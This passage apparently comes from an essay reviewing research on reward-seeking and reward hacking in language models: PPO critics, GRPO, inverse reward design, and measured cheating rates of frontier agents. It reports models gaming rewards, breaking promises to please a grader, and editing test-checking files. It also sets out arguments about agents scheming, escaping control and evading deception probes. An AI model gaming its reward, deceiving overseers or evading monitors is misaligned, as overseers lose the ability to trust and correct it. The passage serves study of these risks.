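- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
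- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second, stricter prediction is about what causes the behaviour. To refute it, researchers would also need evidence that the behaviour didn't come from what the model had read about misbehaving AIs.

### Many tasks, one grader

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to ask when training should favour thinking about reward. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share that do. At its core is a rule like the one for the corridor's actor, in which the log-odds of such reasoning change at a rate proportional to

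p(1 − p) × (success rate with it − success rate without it).

If thinking about the grader helps, p rises. But the model is also learning skills specific to each task. Once these skills work as well as thinking about the grader, the difference in brackets is zero and p stops rising, so reasoning about reward can only spread before then.

Training on varied tasks helps reward-seeking spread, because the habit of asking what the grader will reward can carry over to every task that has a grader, while skill at one puzzle may be useless for the next. When p is small, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so a habit that starts out ten times rarer gets about a tenth of the push. In the simplest case, it then needs about ten times as much help from other tasks to take over in the same time. In the post's calculations, the boundary between training runs that produce reward-seeking and those that don't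 is roughly a straight line when the initial share and the number of tasks are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, training on more varied tasks, has a problem if the agent pursues reward itself. Adding levels where the coin has moved away from the wall distinguishes an agent that seeks the coin from one that heads for the wall. But added levels can't separate seeking reward from the behavior that training rewards, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards scores well however varied the tasks are.

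These results come from equations, and no experiment has tested them on a real training run. The equations assume that reasoning about reward has an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do. They also assume that improving at one doesn't help with the other, which the post calls unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that reasoning about reward takes effort, so a model that needs the task-specific skills anyway may gain little from adding it.

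The starting share also matters in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, where the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first, because strategies that succeed early get more practice. This fits Turner's revised view that the text a model was trained on beforehand affects whether it comes to seek reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

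A model that wants to please its developers and a model that wants to please its grader behave alike as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is how much the difference in beliefs changes behaviour:

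gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the developers prefer it).

The rate is how often the model shows the behavior being measured, and the logit is the log-odds of that rate. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can then finish its coding task only by using it.

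| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it read any documents, so the main effect came from the documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. After reading them, a model that had usually broken its promise kept it, even though the same documents said the company's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

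The rise also appeared in harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late model sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Gaps between sources other than the grader changed much less, which makes it less likely that later models had simply become more responsive to any document they read. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

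Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the files that check their code. On one style choice, switching the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. The shift for Kimi K2.5 grew less, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one way of cheating.

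To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tried to identify that party from the gaps. This mostly worked, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Reading the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

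According to Højmark and colleagues' review of earlier work, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Thoughts about a grader were therefore present while that model was earning reward, and they helped it earn more. According to Turner's own account, training will strengthen thoughts under these conditions.

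None of these results clearly refutes Turner's predictions. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it seeks approval only as a means to something else. In the promise test, the model that sided with a task-focused grader also finished its task, so it didn't have to choose between the grader and the task. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, well short of 70%. These actions often consisted of reading the grading script, which doesn't alter the reward.

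Redwood's models come closer, because they changed the files that decided whether they earned reward. It is debatable whether that counts as influencing the reward signal or as another unintended way to pass a test. Højmark and colleagues also don't report how often these models would give up a finished task for reward across varied settings. Turner's predictions have held so far, but his conditions don't cover a model that never touches its reward and is honest only when it believes the grader rewards honesty.

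## Critics in the training of language models

The arguments about critics come mostly from work on games and simulated robots, where the actor and critic are separate and easy to examine. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, but since 2025 many have done this without a critic. A faulty critic could therefore give a language model the wrong goal only if its developers used a critic to train it.

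### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action. The state is the user's request and everything the model has written so far in reply. If the model is an agent that runs commands on a computer, the state also includes their output.

The language model is the actor, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. For tasks such as writing a helpful reply, the reward usually comes from a reward model. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic checker that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. The reward typically arrives only once, after the last token.

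In PPO, the critic is a value network, usually a second language model whose output layer produces a single number. At each point in the text, it predicts the final reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no discounting, the true value at any point is the chance that the model will answer correctly. Suppose that chance is 50% until the model writes down a method that works, and then rises to 90%. With an accurate critic, the temporal-difference error at that step is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4.

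Answers can run to thousands of tokens, so with λ fixed at 0.95 the final reward would hardly affect the ratings of the early ones. Many developers instead raise λ with the length of the answer, T:

λ = 1 − 1/(αT).

When α is 1.5, the real outcome makes up at least half of every token's rating, and the critic's later predictions make up the rest. When α is 0.1, the ratings of early tokens come almost entirely from the critic.

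### Comparing answers instead of training a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program rates each one against the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

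| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the reasoning in answer 2 is sound until a mistake in the last line, training discourages the reasoning as much as the mistake. Such errors average out over enough answers, but they make each update noisier. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

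The group's mean serves as the baseline, which in PPO comes from the critic. The mean includes each answer's own reward, which only scales the advantages down. In the last column, 0.75 is three quarters of the gap between answer 1's reward and the average of the other three. Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, changes the relative weight of different questions. With 16 answers, a single correct one gets +3.87, while eight correct ones get +1 each. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason.

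GRPO spread after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, which take up memory, complicate the software and often give unreliable value estimates.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training without a critic still uses information about value. The calculation that adjusts the model for a late token runs back through the model's processing of earlier tokens. In a simplified version with continuous actions, this backward signal equals, on average, the rate at which value changes with the state. With real tokens, the two are only approximately equal. The signal adjusts the actor's weights but doesn't produce a separate score that could overrate a state.

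### When a critic is worth having

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The tasks were two simulated control problems, mathematics questions answered in a single reply, and computer tasks in which an agent ran commands for up to 64 turns. The runs differed in batch size (the number of answers or episodes behind each update) and in how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

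PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On the computer tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512. At 2,048, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

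Their explanation is the trade-off between bias and noise. They measure how closely an update follows the true policy gradient by the cosine of the angle between the two, where 1 is a perfect match:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν (nu) measures the noise, and c is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach. With invented values for the two methods, the formula gives:

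| Batch size | PPO (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Longer tasks spread one reward over more actions, which adds noise and favours using a critic. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted five steps. It needed a batch size of 256 with 25 steps and 65,536 with 200 steps. In HalfCheetah, GRPO never caught up with the most lightly bootstrapped PPO on the two longer versions of the task.

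Which method needs less computing time also depends on the batch size. On the computer tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. These computer-task results come from one training run per setting. The critics also had information that the actor lacked, such as the reference answer or the grading tests, so critics without it might have performed worse.

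### Critics that miss the turning point

A critic is supposed to show which steps in an answer raised or lowered the chance of success. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested this by stopping answers partway and having the model finish each one 128 to 256 times. The share of correct endings, a good estimate of the true value at that point, often rose or fell sharply within a few steps. The PPO critic's output stayed comparatively flat and sometimes moved the wrong way, a pattern they call *value flattening*.

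Part of their explanation is a property of the critic's training error. Without discounting or bootstrapping, the critic has the same target at every token, namely the final reward R. If vₜ is its output at token t and v̄ is its average output over the T tokens of the answer, then

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the critic's outputs within the answer, so any variation adds to the error. Take the model whose chance of success rises from 50% to 90% halfway through, and suppose it answers correctly. An accurate critic outputs 0.5 for the first half and 0.9 for the second, so its error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. A constant output of 0.7 would have no variance, and its error would be 0.09.

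Over all answers, an accurate critic can still do better than a flat one. If the chance instead falls to 10% at the midpoint in half of all answers, the accurate critic's average error is 0.17, while a critic that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Enough data should therefore favour the accurate critic. But each answer supplies only one outcome and doesn't show where the chance changed, so a critic may need a great many answers to learn this. Li and colleagues add a second cause: neighbouring tokens share almost all their preceding text, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update and makes nearby predictions more alike.

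Their remedy trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. This cut the critic's error at the first three points by 36%, 11% and 21%. The actors' average accuracy on seven mathematics tests also improved.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
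| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The results depended on where the points were placed. With three points placed at random, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Leaving out the extra point near the end of long answers lowered accuracy only to 44.1%, but raised repetitive output from 1.1% to 18.3%.

With λ at 1, a critic that predicted the same value at every token would give every token in an answer the same advantage, much as GRPO does, but it would require training a second network.

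### Larger models

In October 2026, Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained models with critics at sizes from 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters (*S3AC*). They found that a model early in training writes few correct long answers, which leaves the critic little to learn from, so they trained the critic beforehand on answers from models of different strengths. They also loosened a standard limit on the size of updates, because large gradients in the critic's new output layer had been shrinking the updates to the rest of the network.

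With a 397-billion-parameter model, the critic-based method averaged 87.3% on five tests, compared with 85.1% for an improved version of GRPO. With a 35-billion-parameter model, it averaged 80.5% on seven tests, compared with 76.4%. The larger model gives the cleaner comparison, because the critic also helped choose the smaller model's training questions, and the GRPO version had no such help.

The gap was wider when the 35-billion-parameter model wrote only one answer per question, so GRPO had no group of answers to compare. With a critic, the model reached 80.9%. Two critic-free methods designed for single answers peaked at 70.4% and 67.4% and then got worse. But on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a critic-free method scored slightly higher, at 30.4% compared with 29.8% with a critic.

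To choose questions, the program combines the critic's prediction with the model's past results to estimate its chance of success, p. It then favours questions where

4p(1 − p)

is high, which is greatest at p = 0.5. This gives the critic a new kind of influence. If it wrongly predicted near-certain success on some type of question, the model would practise that type less often, and the critic would have fewer chances to correct its mistake. Shen and colleagues limit this risk by counting past results and by giving every question some chance of selection.

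### Gaming without a critic

Training without a critic eliminates critic errors, but errors in the reward still affect the actor. Suppose the one successful answer in the group of four is a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Its advantage is still +1.73, and training makes every token in it more likely, including any reasoning that led to the trick.

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao observed models gaming the reward in GRPO runs (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*). They turned a set of small grid games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to play them. Each game has an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden score that measures how well the model does what the designers wanted.

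In Boat Race, models receive observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow, much like the agent at the rewarded checkpoint in the corridor. At 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

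Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on the loop before they had tried a full lap. In Boat Race, the reward seems to explain more than poor exploration does. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and achieved a hidden score of 48. Its observed reward was only 24, barely more than the loop earned, so even a model that had tried both would have gained little by switching to laps.

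In another game, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it lowers the hidden score when the supervisor is absent. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although this run stopped before training had settled. Smaller models still learned the shortcut when the researchers used a method that rates individual steps by comparing actions taken from the same position. This suggests that a critic's more detailed ratings wouldn't have helped either, though nobody tested a critic.

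GRPO also does not remove the actor's own mistakes. In a game where the observed reward and hidden score were the same, some models learned to walk into the water and die. Each step took 1 off the score, so dying quickly scored higher than wandering, and the models had not learned to reach the goal, which would have scored higher still. An actor could also misgeneralize without a critic. In CoinRun, GRPO would reinforce successful runs whether the actor was following the coin or the wall.

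These were small models in simple games, so the results show that gaming can develop without a critic, but not how common it is when larger models are trained.

### Which arguments about critics carry over

A trained language model needs only its actor to write text, so developers normally discard the critic after training. Byrnes's worry about plans that fool a critic does not apply in that case. It does apply if developers keep the critic and use it to steer a search, for example by having the model write ten possible next steps and continuing with the one the critic scores highest. Choosing the best of many answers with a reward model carries a similar risk, but the errors are in the reward rather than in a critic.

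A language model can also compare plans in its written reasoning. Its preferences among them come from the actor's weights, so there is no separate critic to inspect or repair. Arguments about planners may still apply to such a model, but only as arguments about what the actor has learned.

During PPO training, critic errors can still affect the actor. With λ at 1, their effects cancel on average, although Li and colleagues point out that they don't cancel exactly in a finite batch or over repeated updates. With λ below 1, a consistent error could affect the actor more. For instance, if a critic assigned too high a value to confident-sounding reasoning, training would reinforce that style until the critic's estimates improved. The actor could learn an unintended habit this way, but the 2026 comparisons of PPO and GRPO measured accuracy and didn't test for such habits.

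### Cheating in current models

Gaming persists in the newest models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in a Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

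| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

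The cheating rates can't show whether a critic contributed to the cheating, because they were measured on finished models, and Çağatan and Zhao describe the training recipes of frontier models as proprietary. The rates also range from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models alone, and those models could differ in many ways besides the use of a critic.

Some developers of open-weight models disclose more. Shen and colleagues cite reports by the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, as examples of critic-free training. InternetUA lists Moonshot among the developers whose open models cheated most. If Moonshot trained the tested model entirely without a critic, critic errors can't explain its cheating, but its rewards, its training tasks or a lack of safety training could. To isolate the critic's effect, researchers would have to train the same model on the same flawed reward with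 and without a critic and compare how often each version cheats.

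## Proposals that change the reward

Training without a critic does not fix a bad reward, so some researchers propose changing where the reward comes from. For example, users could adjust the reward as the agent learns, the agent could treat the written reward as evidence of what its designers meant, or the reward could depend on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions.

### A reward that users can adjust

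In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. They object to rewards based on what an expert thinks of an action before seeing its results, because the agent then can't discover anything the expert would fail to appreciate. An expert might mark down an odd cake recipe that people would enjoy eating. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people found the cake tasty.

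The world offers plenty of grounded signals, including heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels, but no single one captures what a user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine them. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and it outputs the reward. Users say how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network accordingly. This gives two levels of optimization:

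upper level: choose w to maximize the user's satisfaction with π_w
lower level: choose π_w to maximize the expected return under r_w

Here w stands for the weights of the reward network, r_w is the reward it outputs, and π_w is the policy the agent learns from that reward. Users need to comment only occasionally, because the measurements supply a reward at every step between comments.

One of their examples is a user who asks to get fitter and receives a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Leaving out heart rate, a simple version would be

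r = w₁ × (thousands of steps) + w₂ × (hours of sleep).

The table gives the daily reward for three routines, with w₁ fixed at 1. The numbers are invented.

| Routine | Recorded steps | Hours of sleep | Reward, w₂ = 1 | Reward, w₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Overtraining | 20,000 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 | 108 | 140 |

Given the first two routines and equal weights, the agent pushes the user to overtrain. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network raises the weight on sleep to 5, and moderate exercise then earns more reward. Silver and Sutton hope for the same kind of correction in more serious cases. If an agent were making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other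 when someone games them. They concede that such correction doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

### Forced feedback and bad options

The paint shaker comes from Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If the reward counts the steps a tracker registers, the agent can take the tracker from the user and shake it. In the table, this matches moderate exercise on sleep and beats it on steps, so it earns more reward than moderate exercise whenever w₁ is positive. If w₁ is 0, only sleep counts, and the agent could drug the user. If w₁ is negative, the agent has a reason to stop the user from walking. No pair of weights makes moderate exercise the best option once the agent can do these things.

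Byrnes imagines a larger version with 100 measurements and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every mixture of these measurements would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever way of choosing a mixture doesn't help.

Byrnes admits that this is his reading of a vague description. The network that Silver and Sutton propose could do more than compute a weighted sum. For example, it could stop counting steps after 10,000, or detect that the user's heart rate stays at its resting level while the tracker reports a sprint. Byrnes replies that a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it. This is a prediction about very capable agents, which the paint shaker example illustrates but can't prove. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a 2026 blog post, makes the more modest objection that the chapter doesn't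 explain which observations should become rewards, or which signal should take priority when two conflict.

Silver and Sutton note that one can regard user feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the lower-level reward as a means of increasing it. Byrnes argues that the agent can then get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback or by changing the people.

Manipulation could also arise without the agent planning it. Suppose one setting of the network produces an honest coach that users rate 7 out of 10, and another produces a flattering coach that they rate 9. The upper level then moves towards the setting that produces the flatterer, even if the agent never considers its ratings.

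Byrnes expects the usual trial-and-error corrections to keep working, and to keep making money, until an agent plans well enough to treat them as an obstacle. The critic also delays corrections, because a complaint can change the reward at once but the critic's value estimates change only as the agent collects new experience. In the meantime, the agent still uses the old estimates to rank its plans, including any plans for dealing with the complaint.

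A commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful, because gaming the reward also limits an agent's abilities. An agent that learns to write papers that merely look good won't become a great scientist, so companies may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very dangerous. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which an agent's owner asks it to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking that the money is in the bank. An agent that can learn from such rare rewards could become very useful without caring about its owner, and the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the button. But Byrnes doesn't think the button would produce good alignment research, because wrong arguments can also convince people to press it.

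His pessimism applies mainly to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models get much of their apparent kindness from imitating human text. Silver and Sutton's leading example, the theorem prover AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. A general agent trained this way might keep some human habits, but it isn't clear how many would remain after so much further training.

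### Silver's and Sutton's later positions

Silver said on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025 that he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that safety would need an enormous amount of research. But he thought a system that understood people's signs of distress could be more adaptable, and so safer, than present ones. He has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Investors evidently take the approach seriously, but the funding doesn't show which reward function the company will use.

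Sutton replied to Byrnes on X and has described his wider views in talks. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that certain people and organizations stoke exaggerated fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

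These talks concern how people should regard advanced AI, while Byrnes's objection concerns what an agent would learn from a particular reward function. Byrnes also quotes another talk, in which Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. He answers that Sutton's own chapter predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that anyone can reason about their motives in the same way.

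### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to make the agent uncertain about its reward before it acts, whereas user feedback corrects the reward afterward. The agent should rely on the reward in situations the reward's designers considered and treat it as less certain elsewhere.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain a robot crosses. The agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true weights, w, from the weights the designers wrote, w̃:

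P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the weights w were to begin with. φ(w̃) lists the features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, so w · φ(w̃) is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β (beta) measures how reliably the designers pick rewards that lead to good behaviour. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward they could have written, and dividing by it turns the scores into probabilities.

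Suppose the designers test a robot on a map where it can reach its target over five squares of dirt or three of grass. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1. The designers set the penalty for each grass square to 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. If they had set it to 1, the robot would have taken the grass route. The robot initially assigns equal probability to two possible values for the true grass penalty, 3 and 1.

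| True cost of grass | Return on dirt | Return on grass | Chance that the designers write 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | −9 | 98% |
| 1 | −5 | −3 | 12% |

Given the reward, the robot assigns the higher cost a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%. If it assumed its designers were less reliable and set β to 0.1, the probability would be 57%.

Suppose the robot later meets lava. The designers never thought of lava, so its penalty in the written reward is 0. The test map had no lava either, so every reward they could have written led to a route with no lava squares. The true penalty for lava is therefore multiplied by zero throughout the formula and has no effect on the result. The written 0 leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

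On a new map, the short route crosses four squares of lava and the detour crosses ten of dirt. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava, because it loses 0 points there instead of 10 on the detour. A robot that thinks each lava square has a 50% chance of losing it 100 points expects to lose 200 on the short route, so it takes the detour. If it thinks the chance is only 1%, it expects to lose 4 and crosses the lava. To guard against this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample plausible rewards and choose the plan whose worst result across the sample is best. In their grid experiments, agents that planned this way entered lava much less often than agents that took the written reward literally.

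Such caution will also make the robot avoid a harmless new surface if it can't rule out that the surface is very bad. The caution only works if the robot recognizes that a surface is new. If its camera represents lava as reddish dirt, the formula will give lava roughly the same reward as dirt.

An actor-critic agent needs a further change, because an ordinary critic predicts the return for one reward function and so does not represent uncertainty about which reward function is correct. The critic could instead predict how many squares of each terrain the agent will cross, and the agent could use those counts to calculate the return under each plausible reward function. The counts could still be wrong in unfamiliar places.

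### What the method assumes about designers

The formula works only if the agent's model of how its designers choose a reward is roughly correct. The formula assumes that they had a known training environment in mind and chose the reward for the behaviour it produces there. Trial-and-error design, as in the self-driving papers, partly fits this description.

But designers may also keep a crash penalty low to help an untrained agent learn. An inference program that didn't account for this would treat their choice of a low penalty over a higher one as evidence that they don't much mind crashes. Similarly, the rewards that experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty were mostly evidence about how good each situation was on its own, but the formula would treat them as evidence about behaviour.

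The method does better with harmless hints. In the corridor, a checkpoint reward too small to cause looping leads to the same route as no checkpoint reward. The formula therefore leaves largely open whether the designers valued the checkpoint for itself or added the reward to help the agent learn. An agent that took the written reward literally would treat the checkpoint as part of the goal and might start looping in a corridor where the coin was worth less.

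Later work gave the agent more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then infers one reward that explains them all. In user studies, this was faster than writing one reward for all the environments together, and it gave better results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the program ask designers to choose between rewards, using the questions it expects to be most informative. Neither method can learn the right penalty for lava unless one of the environments contains lava.

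More evidence also doesn't help if the true reward isn't among the candidates the agent considers. For example, if the designers care about noise and the agent's features don't include it, the agent will settle on whichever candidate best fits the evidence. It may then become confident in a wrong reward and stop being cautious.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Adjusted and inferred rewards normally depend on what happens in the world. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, and he says almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that *scheme*, meaning they act cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

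His argument starts from the fact that a penalty for stealing is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a theft earns the agent 5 and getting caught costs it 20. If q is the chance of getting caught, the expected reward is

5 − 20q.

The result is −5 when half of all thefts are caught, so training discourages stealing, but +3 when only a tenth are caught, so training reinforces it. An agent that can tell these situations apart learns to steal when it is unlikely to be caught. Byrnes expects the agent to progress from small infractions to acts such as secretly copying itself out of the lab and gathering money and power.

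An agent that can't tell the situations apart might instead learn a general aversion to stealing, if it is caught often enough. The argument therefore becomes stronger as agents get better at judging their chances of being caught, but it doesn't show how far the habit will spread. In the tests of OpenAI's o3, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed about its grader, which suggests that the concern is realistic. Byrnes developed the argument for agents that work somewhat like the human brain, but he thinks it also applies to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

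A few existing rewards depend on the agent's internal state. A curiosity reward, for instance, is higher when something surprises the agent, so it depends on what the agent expected. This dependence alone doesn't prevent gaming, because the agent could keep earning reward by staring at random static, which never becomes predictable. LeCun's fixed cost also comes close to depending on internal state, since it is computed from the world model's description of a situation.

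### Human social drives as a model

Byrnes looks to people for a better example. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers someone a button to press each day. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, pressing it destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea. Most people would refuse the later offers, even though nobody would ever find out. An AI that had repeatedly profited from breaking rules unnoticed would keep pressing the button.

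Byrnes attributes the difference to rewards that people get from their own thoughts. What he calls sympathy reward responds to the belief that a friend is happy or suffering, even when the friend is far away. Approval reward responds to other people's admiration and, more weakly, to imagining it, which people experience as pride. A person who realizes that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment gets the reward only then, although nothing has changed in the outside world. The brain's reward circuits must therefore detect something about what the person is thinking. Byrnes compares this to a basic form of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

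His spider example shows why the detection has to happen inside the reward function. Suppose a person's reward function penalizes the sight of a big spider. When the person closes their eyes, the critic may at first still predict a penalty, because the situation is similar to seeing the spider. But no penalty follows, so the temporal-difference error is positive and the critic soon learns that closed eyes make the spider harmless. If the reward function itself contains a predictor that responds to the thought of a nearby spider, the penalty continues and the critic keeps predicting it. This works only if something stops the predictor from also learning that closed eyes make the spider harmless.

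People are an encouraging but mixed example. Byrnes describes someone who feels proud while mocking a stranger's unfashionable jeans, because friends would approve. A commenter asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes replied that friends do enjoy this to some extent, but that admiration becomes less rewarding when it is guaranteed, so people try to impress someone new. He doesn't claim to know how to build such drives into a machine, since nobody yet understands the circuits that produce them.

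### Training against the inspector

Developers could train a *probe*, a small network that estimates from an AI agent's internal activity whether the agent is planning to deceive someone. They could then subtract 20 from the reward whenever the probe detects a deceptive plan, whether or not a person would have caught it.

The earlier calculation also applies to the probe. Suppose the agent can represent the same theft in two ways, and the probe detects the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The theft still earns 5, so the expected reward is 5 − 18 = −13 for the first and 5 − 1 = +4 for the second. Training therefore discourages the first representation and reinforces the second, which the probe usually misses, even if the agent doesn't know that the probe exists. If honest work earned more than 4, training could still favour it, so the outcome depends partly on which behaviour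 the agent tries first and how often.

Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning was a crude reward of this kind, and it also favoured behaviour that was harder to see. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan write that people can monitor a model's written reasoning for scheming and deception, and they argue that developers must preserve this ability.

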